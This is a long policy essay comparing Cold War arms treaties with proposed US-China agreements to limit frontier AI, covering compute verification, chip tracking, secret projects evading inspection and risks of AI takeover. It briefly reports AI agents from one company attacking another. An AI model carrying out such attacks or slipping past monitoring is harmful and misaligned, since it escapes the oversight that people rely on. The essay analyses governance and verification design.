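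Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains that countries outside the two Cold War blocs had asked for strong verification, but negotiators postponed it because of tension between the superpowers. A government that suspected cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

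The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. It was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme when it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Atlantic Council puts the staff of the secret programme, Biopreparat, at around 60,000. In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused Moscow of breaking the convention. When the scientist Ken Alibek brought the draft of the official denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to a 2013 presentation by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

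In this case, willingness to negotiate limits did not match willingness to accept them. The United States accepted limits before it had a treaty, while the Soviet Union negotiated and signed a treaty without accepting its limits. Stalin had done something similar in 1946, when he approved proposals for inspection while building a bomb. A government's friendly statements about international rules are therefore poor evidence that it intends to limit itself.

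### The INF Treaty, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe. NATO responded by stationing American Pershing II missiles there in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in Geneva. The Pershings could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later described them as "a gun pressed to our temple".

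In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton trace the origins of the INF Treaty to before Gorbachev. Soviet military studies in 1968 and 1972 found that most soldiers advancing across a nuclear battlefield in Europe would die of radiation poisoning. Planners stopped believing they could win a nuclear war but could not admit it, because Communist Party doctrine required victory.

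In January 1986, Gorbachev publicly proposed to eliminate all nuclear weapons in stages. Senior officers had drafted the plan, partly because it would have preserved the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, and they thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. President Reagan liked the idea, though most of his allies and many of his officials opposed it. When the two leaders met in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev agreed to remove the intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but only as part of a package that also limited long-range missiles and Reagan's planned defences in space.

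In early February 1987, the head of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told American visitors that he doubted the talks could make any progress in Reagan's last two years (National Security Archive, 2019). On 26 February, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, separated the missiles from the rest of the package.

Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him with an argument that was mostly about American politics. Yakovlev pointed out that a scandal had weakened Reagan and little time was left before the next election, so Moscow needed a bold move to get any agreement. Gorbachev had also become less afraid of the space defences, partly because Soviet scientists doubted they would work.

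Gorbachev then made large concessions. In April he agreed to destroy the new Oka missile, although the Soviets had tested it only to 400 km, short of the treaty's lower limit of 500 km. He kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May an amateur West German pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

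The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Each country also admitted the other's inspectors. Savranskaya and Blanton credit Moscow in one passage, and Washington in another, with the idea of inspections at any time and place, but they are clear that Soviet willingness to allow them surprised the Americans. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

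### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who was ahead? | What did leaders fear? | Could they check compliance? | What had just changed? | Did observers expect agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | United States, the only country with the bomb | An American monopoly; a secret Soviet bomb | Only with inspectors | The bombing of Hiroshima, then worsening relations | No, at least by the final vote |
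| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States | Nuclear war, fallout, more nuclear states | Yes, from a distance | Cuban crisis; Soviet quarrel with China | Probably not before June 1963 |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Roughly equal | Falling behind; an endless race | Yes, by satellite | Soviet missile build-up; new Soviet view of defences | Unclear |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear; the United States had stopped | Little, since Washington had already disarmed | No | American renunciation; Soviet agreement to a separate treaty | Unclear |
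| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, in the missiles covered | An attack with little warning | Yes, with inspectors | New Soviet leader; missiles separated from space defences | Mostly not, even weeks before the breakthrough |

The evidence about expectations is thin, because people rarely wrote down how likely they thought a treaty was. It is strongest for the 1987 INF Treaty, which well-placed people wrongly doubted would happen. According to the National Security Archive, the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev first met, also didn't look like a breakthrough at the time. But these surprises are weak evidence that an AI agreement is likely, since pessimists must also have been right about many agreements that never happened and were forgotten.

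### Does agreement need a crisis?

Rivals have agreed to limit arms without a recent crisis. The clearest example is the ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after years of negotiation, with no recent confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Biological Weapons Convention didn't follow an emergency either.

Even the test ban owed less to the Cuban crisis than people often think. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Yet afterward Khrushchev offered only about as many inspections as he had accepted in 1961, and he refused a partial ban for several more months.

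A crisis can make both governments more afraid of the arms race, but it can also destroy the trust that restraint depends on. The U-2 incident and the Berlin crisis seem mainly to have destroyed trust. After the Cuban missile crisis, the leaders used secret messages to rebuild some trust, which may be why that crisis helped bring about agreement.

Who suffers from an AI incident could therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and because both companies were American, the attack could frighten both governments without giving either a grievance against the other. If a Chinese company's agents shut down American hospitals, the incident might frighten people more but make an agreement less likely.

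### Does agreement need equal strength?

The Partial Test Ban contradicts this claim, because the United States was ahead in 1963 and its military leaders wanted to stay ahead. The INF Treaty also required very unequal cuts, though the Soviet Union, which gave up more missiles, had more to begin with.

Equality seems to matter most when a deal would fix the rivals' relative positions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of these, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to make American dominance permanent. The test ban didn't have this problem, since the Soviet Union could keep improving its weapons through underground tests.

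This is a reason to doubt that China would accept a pacing agreement that preserved the American lead. A common ceiling on capabilities would let China catch up, but no leading country in the Cold War cases deliberately let a rival catch up in its most important technology.

### Does agreement need verification?

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no means of verification, so they don't need verification to reach an agreement. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept developing biological weapons, which shows why an agreement might need verification to work.

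Verification also affected what the other treaties covered. The test ban excluded the tests that were hardest to detect, and SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them. Only the INF Treaty depended on inspectors at sensitive sites, but eliminating a whole type of weapon made some secrets less important. Soviet officials knew that a version of the Oka missile could fly 600 km and considered hiding this from the Americans, but its exact range mattered much less once both sides had agreed to destroy every Oka.

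### Does agreement need a particular leader?

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that a change of leader can help bring rivals to agreement, and it is fairly strong evidence. Gorbachev accepted cuts that his defence minister considered criminal, and it is hard to imagine his elderly predecessors doing the same. But he built on work by military planners who had lost faith in nuclear war before he took office.

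The test ban contradicts the claim, because Khrushchev and Kennedy both resumed testing in 1961 and both approved the treaty in 1963. Brezhnev led the Soviet Communist Party when Kosygin refused talks in 1967, and still led it when the two countries reached agreement in 1972. President Trump and President Xi could therefore change their current positions while both are still in office, although these cases don't show how likely that is.

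### Why leaving things out helped

Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, left warhead numbers and chemical weapons out of the 1972 agreements, and separated the European missiles from space defences in 1987. With so few cases, the link between narrower terms and agreement could be a coincidence, and almost any treaty leaves something out. Still, the test ban and the INF Treaty both followed quickly once the governments stopped insisting on a larger deal.

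For AI, a comparable step might be to limit only the computing power used in the largest training runs, without restricting existing services or small experiments. Finke points out that such a limit would not stop progress, because companies would still find better data and algorithms. It could slow progress and so count as a pacing agreement, but companies would put more effort into whatever remained legal, as the superpowers did with underground tests. The INF Treaty is the only one of the four that removed a whole class of existing nuclear weapons, and it required by far the most intrusive checks.

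### Crises that produced no treaty

Four of these five cases ended in a treaty, but they don't show that rivals usually reach agreement. Historians write more about treaties than about talks that never started, and people looking for encouraging precedents remember the crisis over Cuba more readily than the one over Berlin.

By a rough count, the histories of these negotiations mention five major shocks: the bombing of Hiroshima, the U-2 incident, the Berlin crisis, the Cuban crisis and the breakdown in relations between 1979 and 1983. The rivals signed an arms control treaty within a year of only one of them, the Cuban crisis. The real share could be lower, because histories of arms control tend to omit crises that had no effect on it. A fair test would list every serious crisis between the superpowers before looking at what followed, and compare those periods with calmer ones.

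The surviving records can also mislead. The archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, so much of what we know about its thinking comes from interviews and memoirs. The former foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on the Oka missile. Transcripts of the meeting show that Akhromeyev arrived only after that discussion had ended.

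### Where AI differs

Arms control often saved governments money. Johnson argued for talks in 1967 partly because they might reduce military budgets, and Gorbachev wanted to free the Soviet economy from the cost of the arms race. But limiting AI would probably cost money, because the systems that worry governments also earn revenue and could speed up economic growth. This makes AI harder to limit, especially for a government that sees clear economic benefits and doubts the dangers.

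Private companies also develop most frontier AI. Cold War leaders had to win over their own generals, as Kennedy did, or overrule them, as Gorbachev did. A US president would have to deal with companies that can lobby Congress and fund campaigns. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for some limits, which the Joint Chiefs never did with nuclear tests. Private ownership could therefore help an agreement if the leading companies kept supporting one.

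During the Cold War, the rivals also shared a clearer fear, because both knew that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be a disaster. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, thinks that concern about the safety of frontier AI could play a similar role, because neither country wants systems that behave in ways their creators didn't intend. But he adds that other dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, are useful to armies and spies, and neither government is likely to give them up. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to convince governments that the danger is real.

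Being behind may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old and simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises continuously with its quality. A country with a basic nuclear arsenal could stop improving it and still feel safe, but a country with last year's AI might not. The contrast would be weaker if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, because crossing that threshold would transform a country's position, as acquiring a nuclear weapon does.

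The speed of AI development is a serious problem for slow diplomacy. The test ban came almost five years after the first formal talks, and the ABM Treaty almost five years after the Glassboro summit. By contrast, Finke cites a large AI data centre that took about four months to build. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research could be fully automated by the end of 2028, a five-year negotiation would finish too late.

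Governments can move much faster once their leaders have decided. The test ban was signed less than two months after Kennedy's speech, and the INF Treaty about ten months after the Politburo's decision. But the negotiators drew on years of earlier work, including the 1958 study of how to detect nuclear explosions. The United States and China have done much less of this work for AI.

Finally, AI has no obvious equivalent of a missile that satellites can count. Software is easy to copy, and the same model can do civilian and military work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, concludes that limits on military AI would probably be even harder to verify than a ban on biological weapons. This is a bigger concern for small systems than for frontier AI, which currently needs huge data centres. Hatz describes a more hopeful study by Baker, who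 argues that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

Some proposals for AI treaties borrow directly from these precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that precedents show governments can adopt such measures, but not that the measures will work for AI. Governments adopted the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975, but for at least its first 15 years it failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history.

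## Could each side check the other, and would a deal last?

The United States and China could probably check each other's chip factories and large data centres, although some of the equipment for checking what the chips are doing doesn't exist yet. Small clusters of chips and research into better algorithms would be much harder to check. The most detailed plan for a deal gives it only about even odds of lasting ten years, even with good checks.

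Leaders are unlikely to sign a deal they can't check, because they would have to tell their own generals and politicians that they were trusting a rival. They are also unlikely to accept checks that reveal too much, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, covers this trade-off between transparency and security, as well as the difficulty of proving a negative. China could show inspectors 100 data centres that obey the rules without proving that it has no hidden one that breaks them.

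### The MIRI draft agreement

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They propose that governments halt advances in AI capabilities until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge.

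The agreement limits the total number of computing operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. These limits are low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The bill from Sanders and Casar starts higher, at 10²⁵. The MIRI team prefers a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms and data make the same amount of compute produce more capable models each year.

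To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that people often use as a unit of compute, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

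A private cluster of 16 H100s would need roughly five years to reach the level this rule bans, but only about 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. This estimate assumes that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training runs get around 40% of that, as they typically do. The rule would be much weaker if someone could link 100 such clusters over the internet, because together they would reach the banned level in about 18 days.

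Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored buildings were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the checking and reduce the number of inspections.

Because better algorithms could let developers get around the limits on chips, the agreement also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training a large model across thousands of home computers would probably fall under the ban. Governments would find the research ban the hardest part of the agreement to check, since a researcher can have an idea without using many chips.

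Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and has too little political support today. They think that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new methods could weaken it later. They also think other countries would have to join. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. These estimates are a good reason to doubt Alexander's view that wider membership is only a courtesy.

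### How Plan A would track the chips

Plan A lets AI keep advancing under a ceiling that both countries raise together, so its inspectors must show each government that the other isn't secretly getting ahead. Alexander describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, one that is safe to join even if the other country cheats as much as it can.

Under the plan, Washington and Beijing would first tell the few companies that make new chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. Production is concentrated enough to make this practical. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN brief.

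The two governments then look for existing chips. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of them. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate seems reasonable for chips in these data centres but more doubtful for the rest. Smugglers have already taken restricted Nvidia chips into China, and the companies' records may not show who ended up with them.

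Nearly all the chips then go to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". The rival's auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Companies also have to publish their research. According to 80,000 Hours, this includes their models' design and training methods, but data centres that serve customers stay private.

Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He discloses that he recently recommended grants to organisations building it. Friedman is less hopeful in his critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.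 Alexander's estimate is probably best read as the time needed with serious government money.

### Could a secret project win?

If investigators find 98.5% of a country's chips, it could still use the other 1.5% to build a powerful AI in secret. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's review, a commenter who appears to have co-written the plan says the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of producing AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing.

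The estimate depends mostly on compute. If nothing else mattered, research that took a leading company one year would take the secret project 30. A new algorithm that needed a tenth of the compute would cut that to three years. The commenter replies that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than leading companies use have been rare.

The plan's openness makes this problem worse, because a secret project could read everything the legal companies publish. Plan A tries to limit the damage by slowing the development of new algorithms and letting most progress come from extra chips, which the secret project wouldn't have. The same commenter thinks a secret project would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because monitors would see its requests.

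A hidden stock of chips would be far more dangerous under a halt than under Plan A. The secret Chinese project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide in early 2029. By the same rough calculation as before, that many chips would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half. In a year they could do about 1,500 times the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1. Under Plan A the legal models would still be well ahead of anything this project built, but under a halt they would have stopped improving. The MIRI team has today's smaller stock of chips in mind, and warns that hardware will spread further the longer governments wait.

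A 10% chance of success may not be low enough to deter cheating, even though in the worked example a country that put the danger of racing at 10% would comply if it had a 44% chance of being caught. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that China might sign mainly to slow the United States down, and then run a secret project as well. China could benefit from signing even if the project failed. Low odds of success would deter this only if China also expected to lose something when the Americans found out.

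### What inspectors could see

Some parts of an agreement would be much easier to check than others.

| What a deal might limit | How to check it | How well this would probably work |
|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced chips | Auditors in a few factories | Well |
| The number and size of large data centres | Satellites, electricity use, sales records | Well |
| What a large data centre is computing | Devices on its cables, repeated calculations, inspectors | Possibly well, but nobody has tried it at full scale |
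| Small clusters of chips | Whistleblowers, short-notice inspections | Poorly |
| Research into algorithms | Publication, interviews, whistleblowers | Poorly |

Most of the recent technical work is about how to check what large data centres compute. The inspecting country needs to do this without being able to copy the other country's models or read its customers' messages. It also can't rely on a monitoring chip from the other country, because the chip might contain a hidden flaw.

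Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, suggest a way around both problems. They would attach a small device called a network tap to every cable that carries information in or out of the data centre. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal its contents. An auditor can later choose a moment and ask for the original data from it. If the operator has changed anything, the hash won't match.

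A match shows that the data is genuine, but the auditor must still find out what the chips did with it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system in which several different kinds of hardware repeat the calculation while the operator's data stays confidential. If the results agree, the chips probably did what the operator claimed. The system also accounts for the data centre's total resources, so that an operator can't do the declared work on half the chips and something else on the rest.

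In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the building would initially cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier, so tapping it would be harder and would probably have to be phased in.

This is encouraging, but the system is still mostly a design. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post that presents the system to other researchers, invites them to look for weaknesses on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The post also says the field lacks people and a shared idea of what to build. A government would want to see skilled attackers fail to fool a working version before relying on it.

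A government could also check some things without the rival's permission. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute. These methods would help find undeclared data centres, much as satellites helped monitor missile silos under SALT I. They would be less useful for working out what a known data centre was doing.

The inspections could expose secrets to a country's own government as well as to its rival. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), another critical essay, argues that Plan A would let governments read almost everything people ask AI to do. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of their customers' requests, but it caps those services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a partial guarantee for another 100 million, and allows up to 100 billion with no such protection. One of the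 plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. If so, the private share should probably be larger, because many Americans who wanted slower AI might reject a deal that let officials read their messages.

### How long would a deal last?

Friedman reports that Plan A gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The commenter under Mowshowitz's review gives a similar figure, about 50% by 2040. By these estimates, the deal is much more likely to fall apart than to be beaten by a secret project. Its authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening at all.

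If the risk were the same every year, a 48% risk of failure over ten years would mean about 6% a year and 28% over the first five years. The early years are probably riskier than average. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, points out that AI tools for enforcing the deal would be weak at first and improve later. In the scenario, agreements become far more stable once reliable lie detection lets officials prove that they aren't cheating. Lie detection might help a great deal with secret projects, but it wouldn't stop a government that openly wanted to leave.

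One of Alexander's two examples of arms control breaking down is New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 and let each country inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. A crisis over Taiwan could damage an AI agreement in the same way, even if both countries had kept to their limits.

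The other is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restricted Iran's production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Alexander says it barely lasted two years. It took effect in January 2016. The inspections worked, and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying in May 2018, when a new American president, Donald Trump, withdrew because he thought it was a bad deal. Beijing would have good reason to remember this when considering an American promise.

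The 48% figure, or about even odds, seems a sensible estimate, although there are too few comparable cases to calculate the odds. The first START treaty ran for its full 15 years and the INF Treaty lasted three decades, which may support a higher figure. However, the Biological Weapons Convention was seriously impaired from the beginning, and the balance of power in AI could change much faster than it did in nuclear weapons. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology and leaders change.

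### The chips left over from a failed deal

A failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than before. Plan A lets the number of chips grow while it limits what companies do with them. If each country had 100 times as much compute when the deal collapsed as when it signed, both could start racing at a speed that was impossible earlier. Mowshowitz notes that Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this the "dry tinder" problem.

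The plan deals with this by making the new chips easy to destroy. 80,000 Hours describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada, next to the United States, so that each could destroy the other's centres without killing anyone or attacking the other's territory. If the deal failed, both countries would lose roughly what they had added since signing.

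The plan's supporters and critics call this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but under this plan both countries agree to the vulnerability in advance, which should make war less likely. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree, and Friedman objects that the plan treats them as convenient pieces of land.

He also doubts that the arrangement would be stable. Nuclear submarines can survive a surprise attack, so a government that receives a warning can wait to see whether it is real. A government has less time to wait if its rival can easily destroy its data centres. During a false alarm, each government might feel pressure to strike first or to seize its chips while it could.

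*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes two further objections. If one country's economy depended less on AI than the other's, its leaders could decide to destroy everyone's chips because their country would suffer less. The danger signal would also be unclear, as it is under MAIM, because a government might have to rely only on experts who disagreed about whether its rival was about to lose control of AI.

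These objections are strong. A kill switch could still be useful if using it required several steps and some delay, but a longer delay would give the other country more time to move or disconnect its chips.

Governments could also avoid the problem by limiting the number of chips from the start. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario says he prefers this approach and would let algorithms keep improving. He thinks restricting chips might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would have fewer chips to race with. But as algorithms improved, a small hidden cluster could do more, so inspectors would have to find almost every chip.

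### Who would decide what is allowed?

Plan A says a lot about how each country would monitor the other but very little about how they would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because tests before release are of little use if a model can learn new abilities afterwards. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban in both countries.

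The critic argues that an international agreement is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a system for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Plan A would give each government the power to wreck much of the other's economy but doesn't specify what they should do before using it. The critic suspects this omission is deliberate, because each country would reject a procedure that favoured the other. With only two main parties, someone else would have to break ties, and neither country is likely to give an outsider that vote.

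One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author also argued that open research and the threat of destroying chips would improve on the present race, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came up. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make leaders less willing to sign, because they would be exchanging an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival.

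The reply is persuasive as a comparison with having no deal, but it doesn't answer the point about signing. The MIRI draft has less of this problem because it starts with numerical limits that stay in force until the parties change them. The parties could still argue about which research was dangerous, but they wouldn't need a new agreement every time AI advanced.

Plan A could adopt this by stating what happens when the two countries disagree. If the ceiling on capabilities stayed the same until both agreed to raise it, either government could slow AI down by refusing. If the ceiling rose on a fixed schedule unless both agreed to stop it, either could keep AI moving by refusing. Washington and Beijing would probably want different rules, depending on which of them was ahead and which was more afraid of AI.

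## Would a US government that wanted control over AI negotiate with China?

A US government that had decided to control frontier AI would probably start with its own companies, because it could do so without anyone else's consent. Its best reason to negotiate with China would be to get more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that a slowdown by the United States alone could gain about a year, while an agreement could gain several years and perhaps decades.

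*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes four ways countries might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each. One of these dangers is "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
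| US National Project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the opinions of a group that wants a halt, so they are not independent evidence in favor of a halt. Light-Touch resembles the AI Futures Project's Plan D, Threat of Sabotage resembles the harsher forms of Plan B, and Off Switch and Halt is closest to Plan S.

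Neither list includes an option in which the United States slows down by itself and hopes China will follow. Kokotajlo acknowledged this gap in the AI Futures Project's list when he spoke to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026.

### Rules at home

*How to pace the US frontier* appeared a week after the AI employees' open letter and sets out four kinds of domestic rule.

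- A temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
- A ban on using new models for AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential disaster, and the government would cap the figure.

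Under the second rule, companies would have to publish most of their safety research. Regulators wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors. The group thinks the fourth rule would work best if competent people ran it, but it would also be the easiest for a hostile government to abuse.

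Domestic rules are attractive mainly because American companies build the most capable models and Washington already has authority over those companies. The rules also require the least from China. They work best if Beijing copies them, but they could still help if it doesn't, as long as Chinese companies can't quickly overtake American ones.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones would lose some of the help they get from following them. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models.

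The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds about the same amount to the lead, halving American research compute would shorten it by about three months. *America First* makes the stronger claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, which would make it much safer for the United States to pace without China.

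The evidence on distillation is thin, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow China less. The defences may be weakest for software work, where they matter most because AI research is mostly software work. ChinaTalk points out that a model's actions stay visible when it writes and tests software, even if the company hides its reasoning.

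### A small slowdown within the lead

Plan C, which slows US AI development only as much as the US lead allows, appeals to officials who worry about safety but won't accept falling behind. It also lets them change their minds.

This assumes that US officials can measure their lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, but MIRI's treaty team estimates about six months. An administration that planned for a year might lose the lead before learning that it had only six months.

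Plan C could also protect the US lead. American companies can't yet keep out a determined state's hackers, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. Several months spent on security could leave the United States further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

A short delay might still leave a great deal of risk. In the AI Futures Project's numerical example, racing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Limiting risk at home while staying ahead of China reduces this to about 40%, which is the combined risk if three companies each run a risk of about 1% a month for 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

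The group chose these numbers for illustration, and many researchers would estimate a much lower danger. But a government that believed numbers close to these would have a strong reason to want a deal, because fear of being overtaken would be keeping it from slowing down further.

### A national project

The government could instead take over frontier development and try to win the race itself. MIRI attributes versions of this idea to Amodei and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so MIRI rates the risk of misuse as low.

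A US government that made this choice would be assuming that it could stay ahead of China, stop China from stealing the results and avoid a war in the meantime. It would then still have to turn better AI into lasting control over its rivals without losing control of the AI or abusing its own power. Kokotajlo worries about such an abuse of power even without a formal project. He told Lawfare that several frontier companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all.

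A national project could make negotiations easier, since a president could promise limits on a programme the government ran. But Beijing would probably regard it as a weapons programme and respond with one of its own. The government might turn to negotiation if the project's scientists found they couldn't control what they were building. One of MIRI's open research questions is how a project would recognise this. The answer matters because the people in charge would have strong reasons to dismiss the warning signs.

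### Holding China back

Plan B's methods for slowing China, as Kokotajlo describes them, range from very strict export controls through cyberattacks to military strikes. The milder methods are attractive because they don't require trust, and Washington already uses them. They depend on China being unable to make, smuggle or rent enough chips, and the harsher methods also depend on it not retaliating in kind.

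Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the chip controls have already failed. He told The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, that the two countries should negotiate over AI safety as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. He has a good case if the controls were meant to stop China from building models close to the frontier, since Kimi K3 did well in July. But if they were meant to limit Chinese compute, the 16-to-one gap is evidence that they are working, though American companies' greater spending must explain part of it.

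If chip controls failed, an administration wouldn't necessarily negotiate with China. It could blame loopholes and tighten the rules, as Washington did in November when it restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and set back work on global rules for AI. If so, pressure on China would make it harder to negotiate later.

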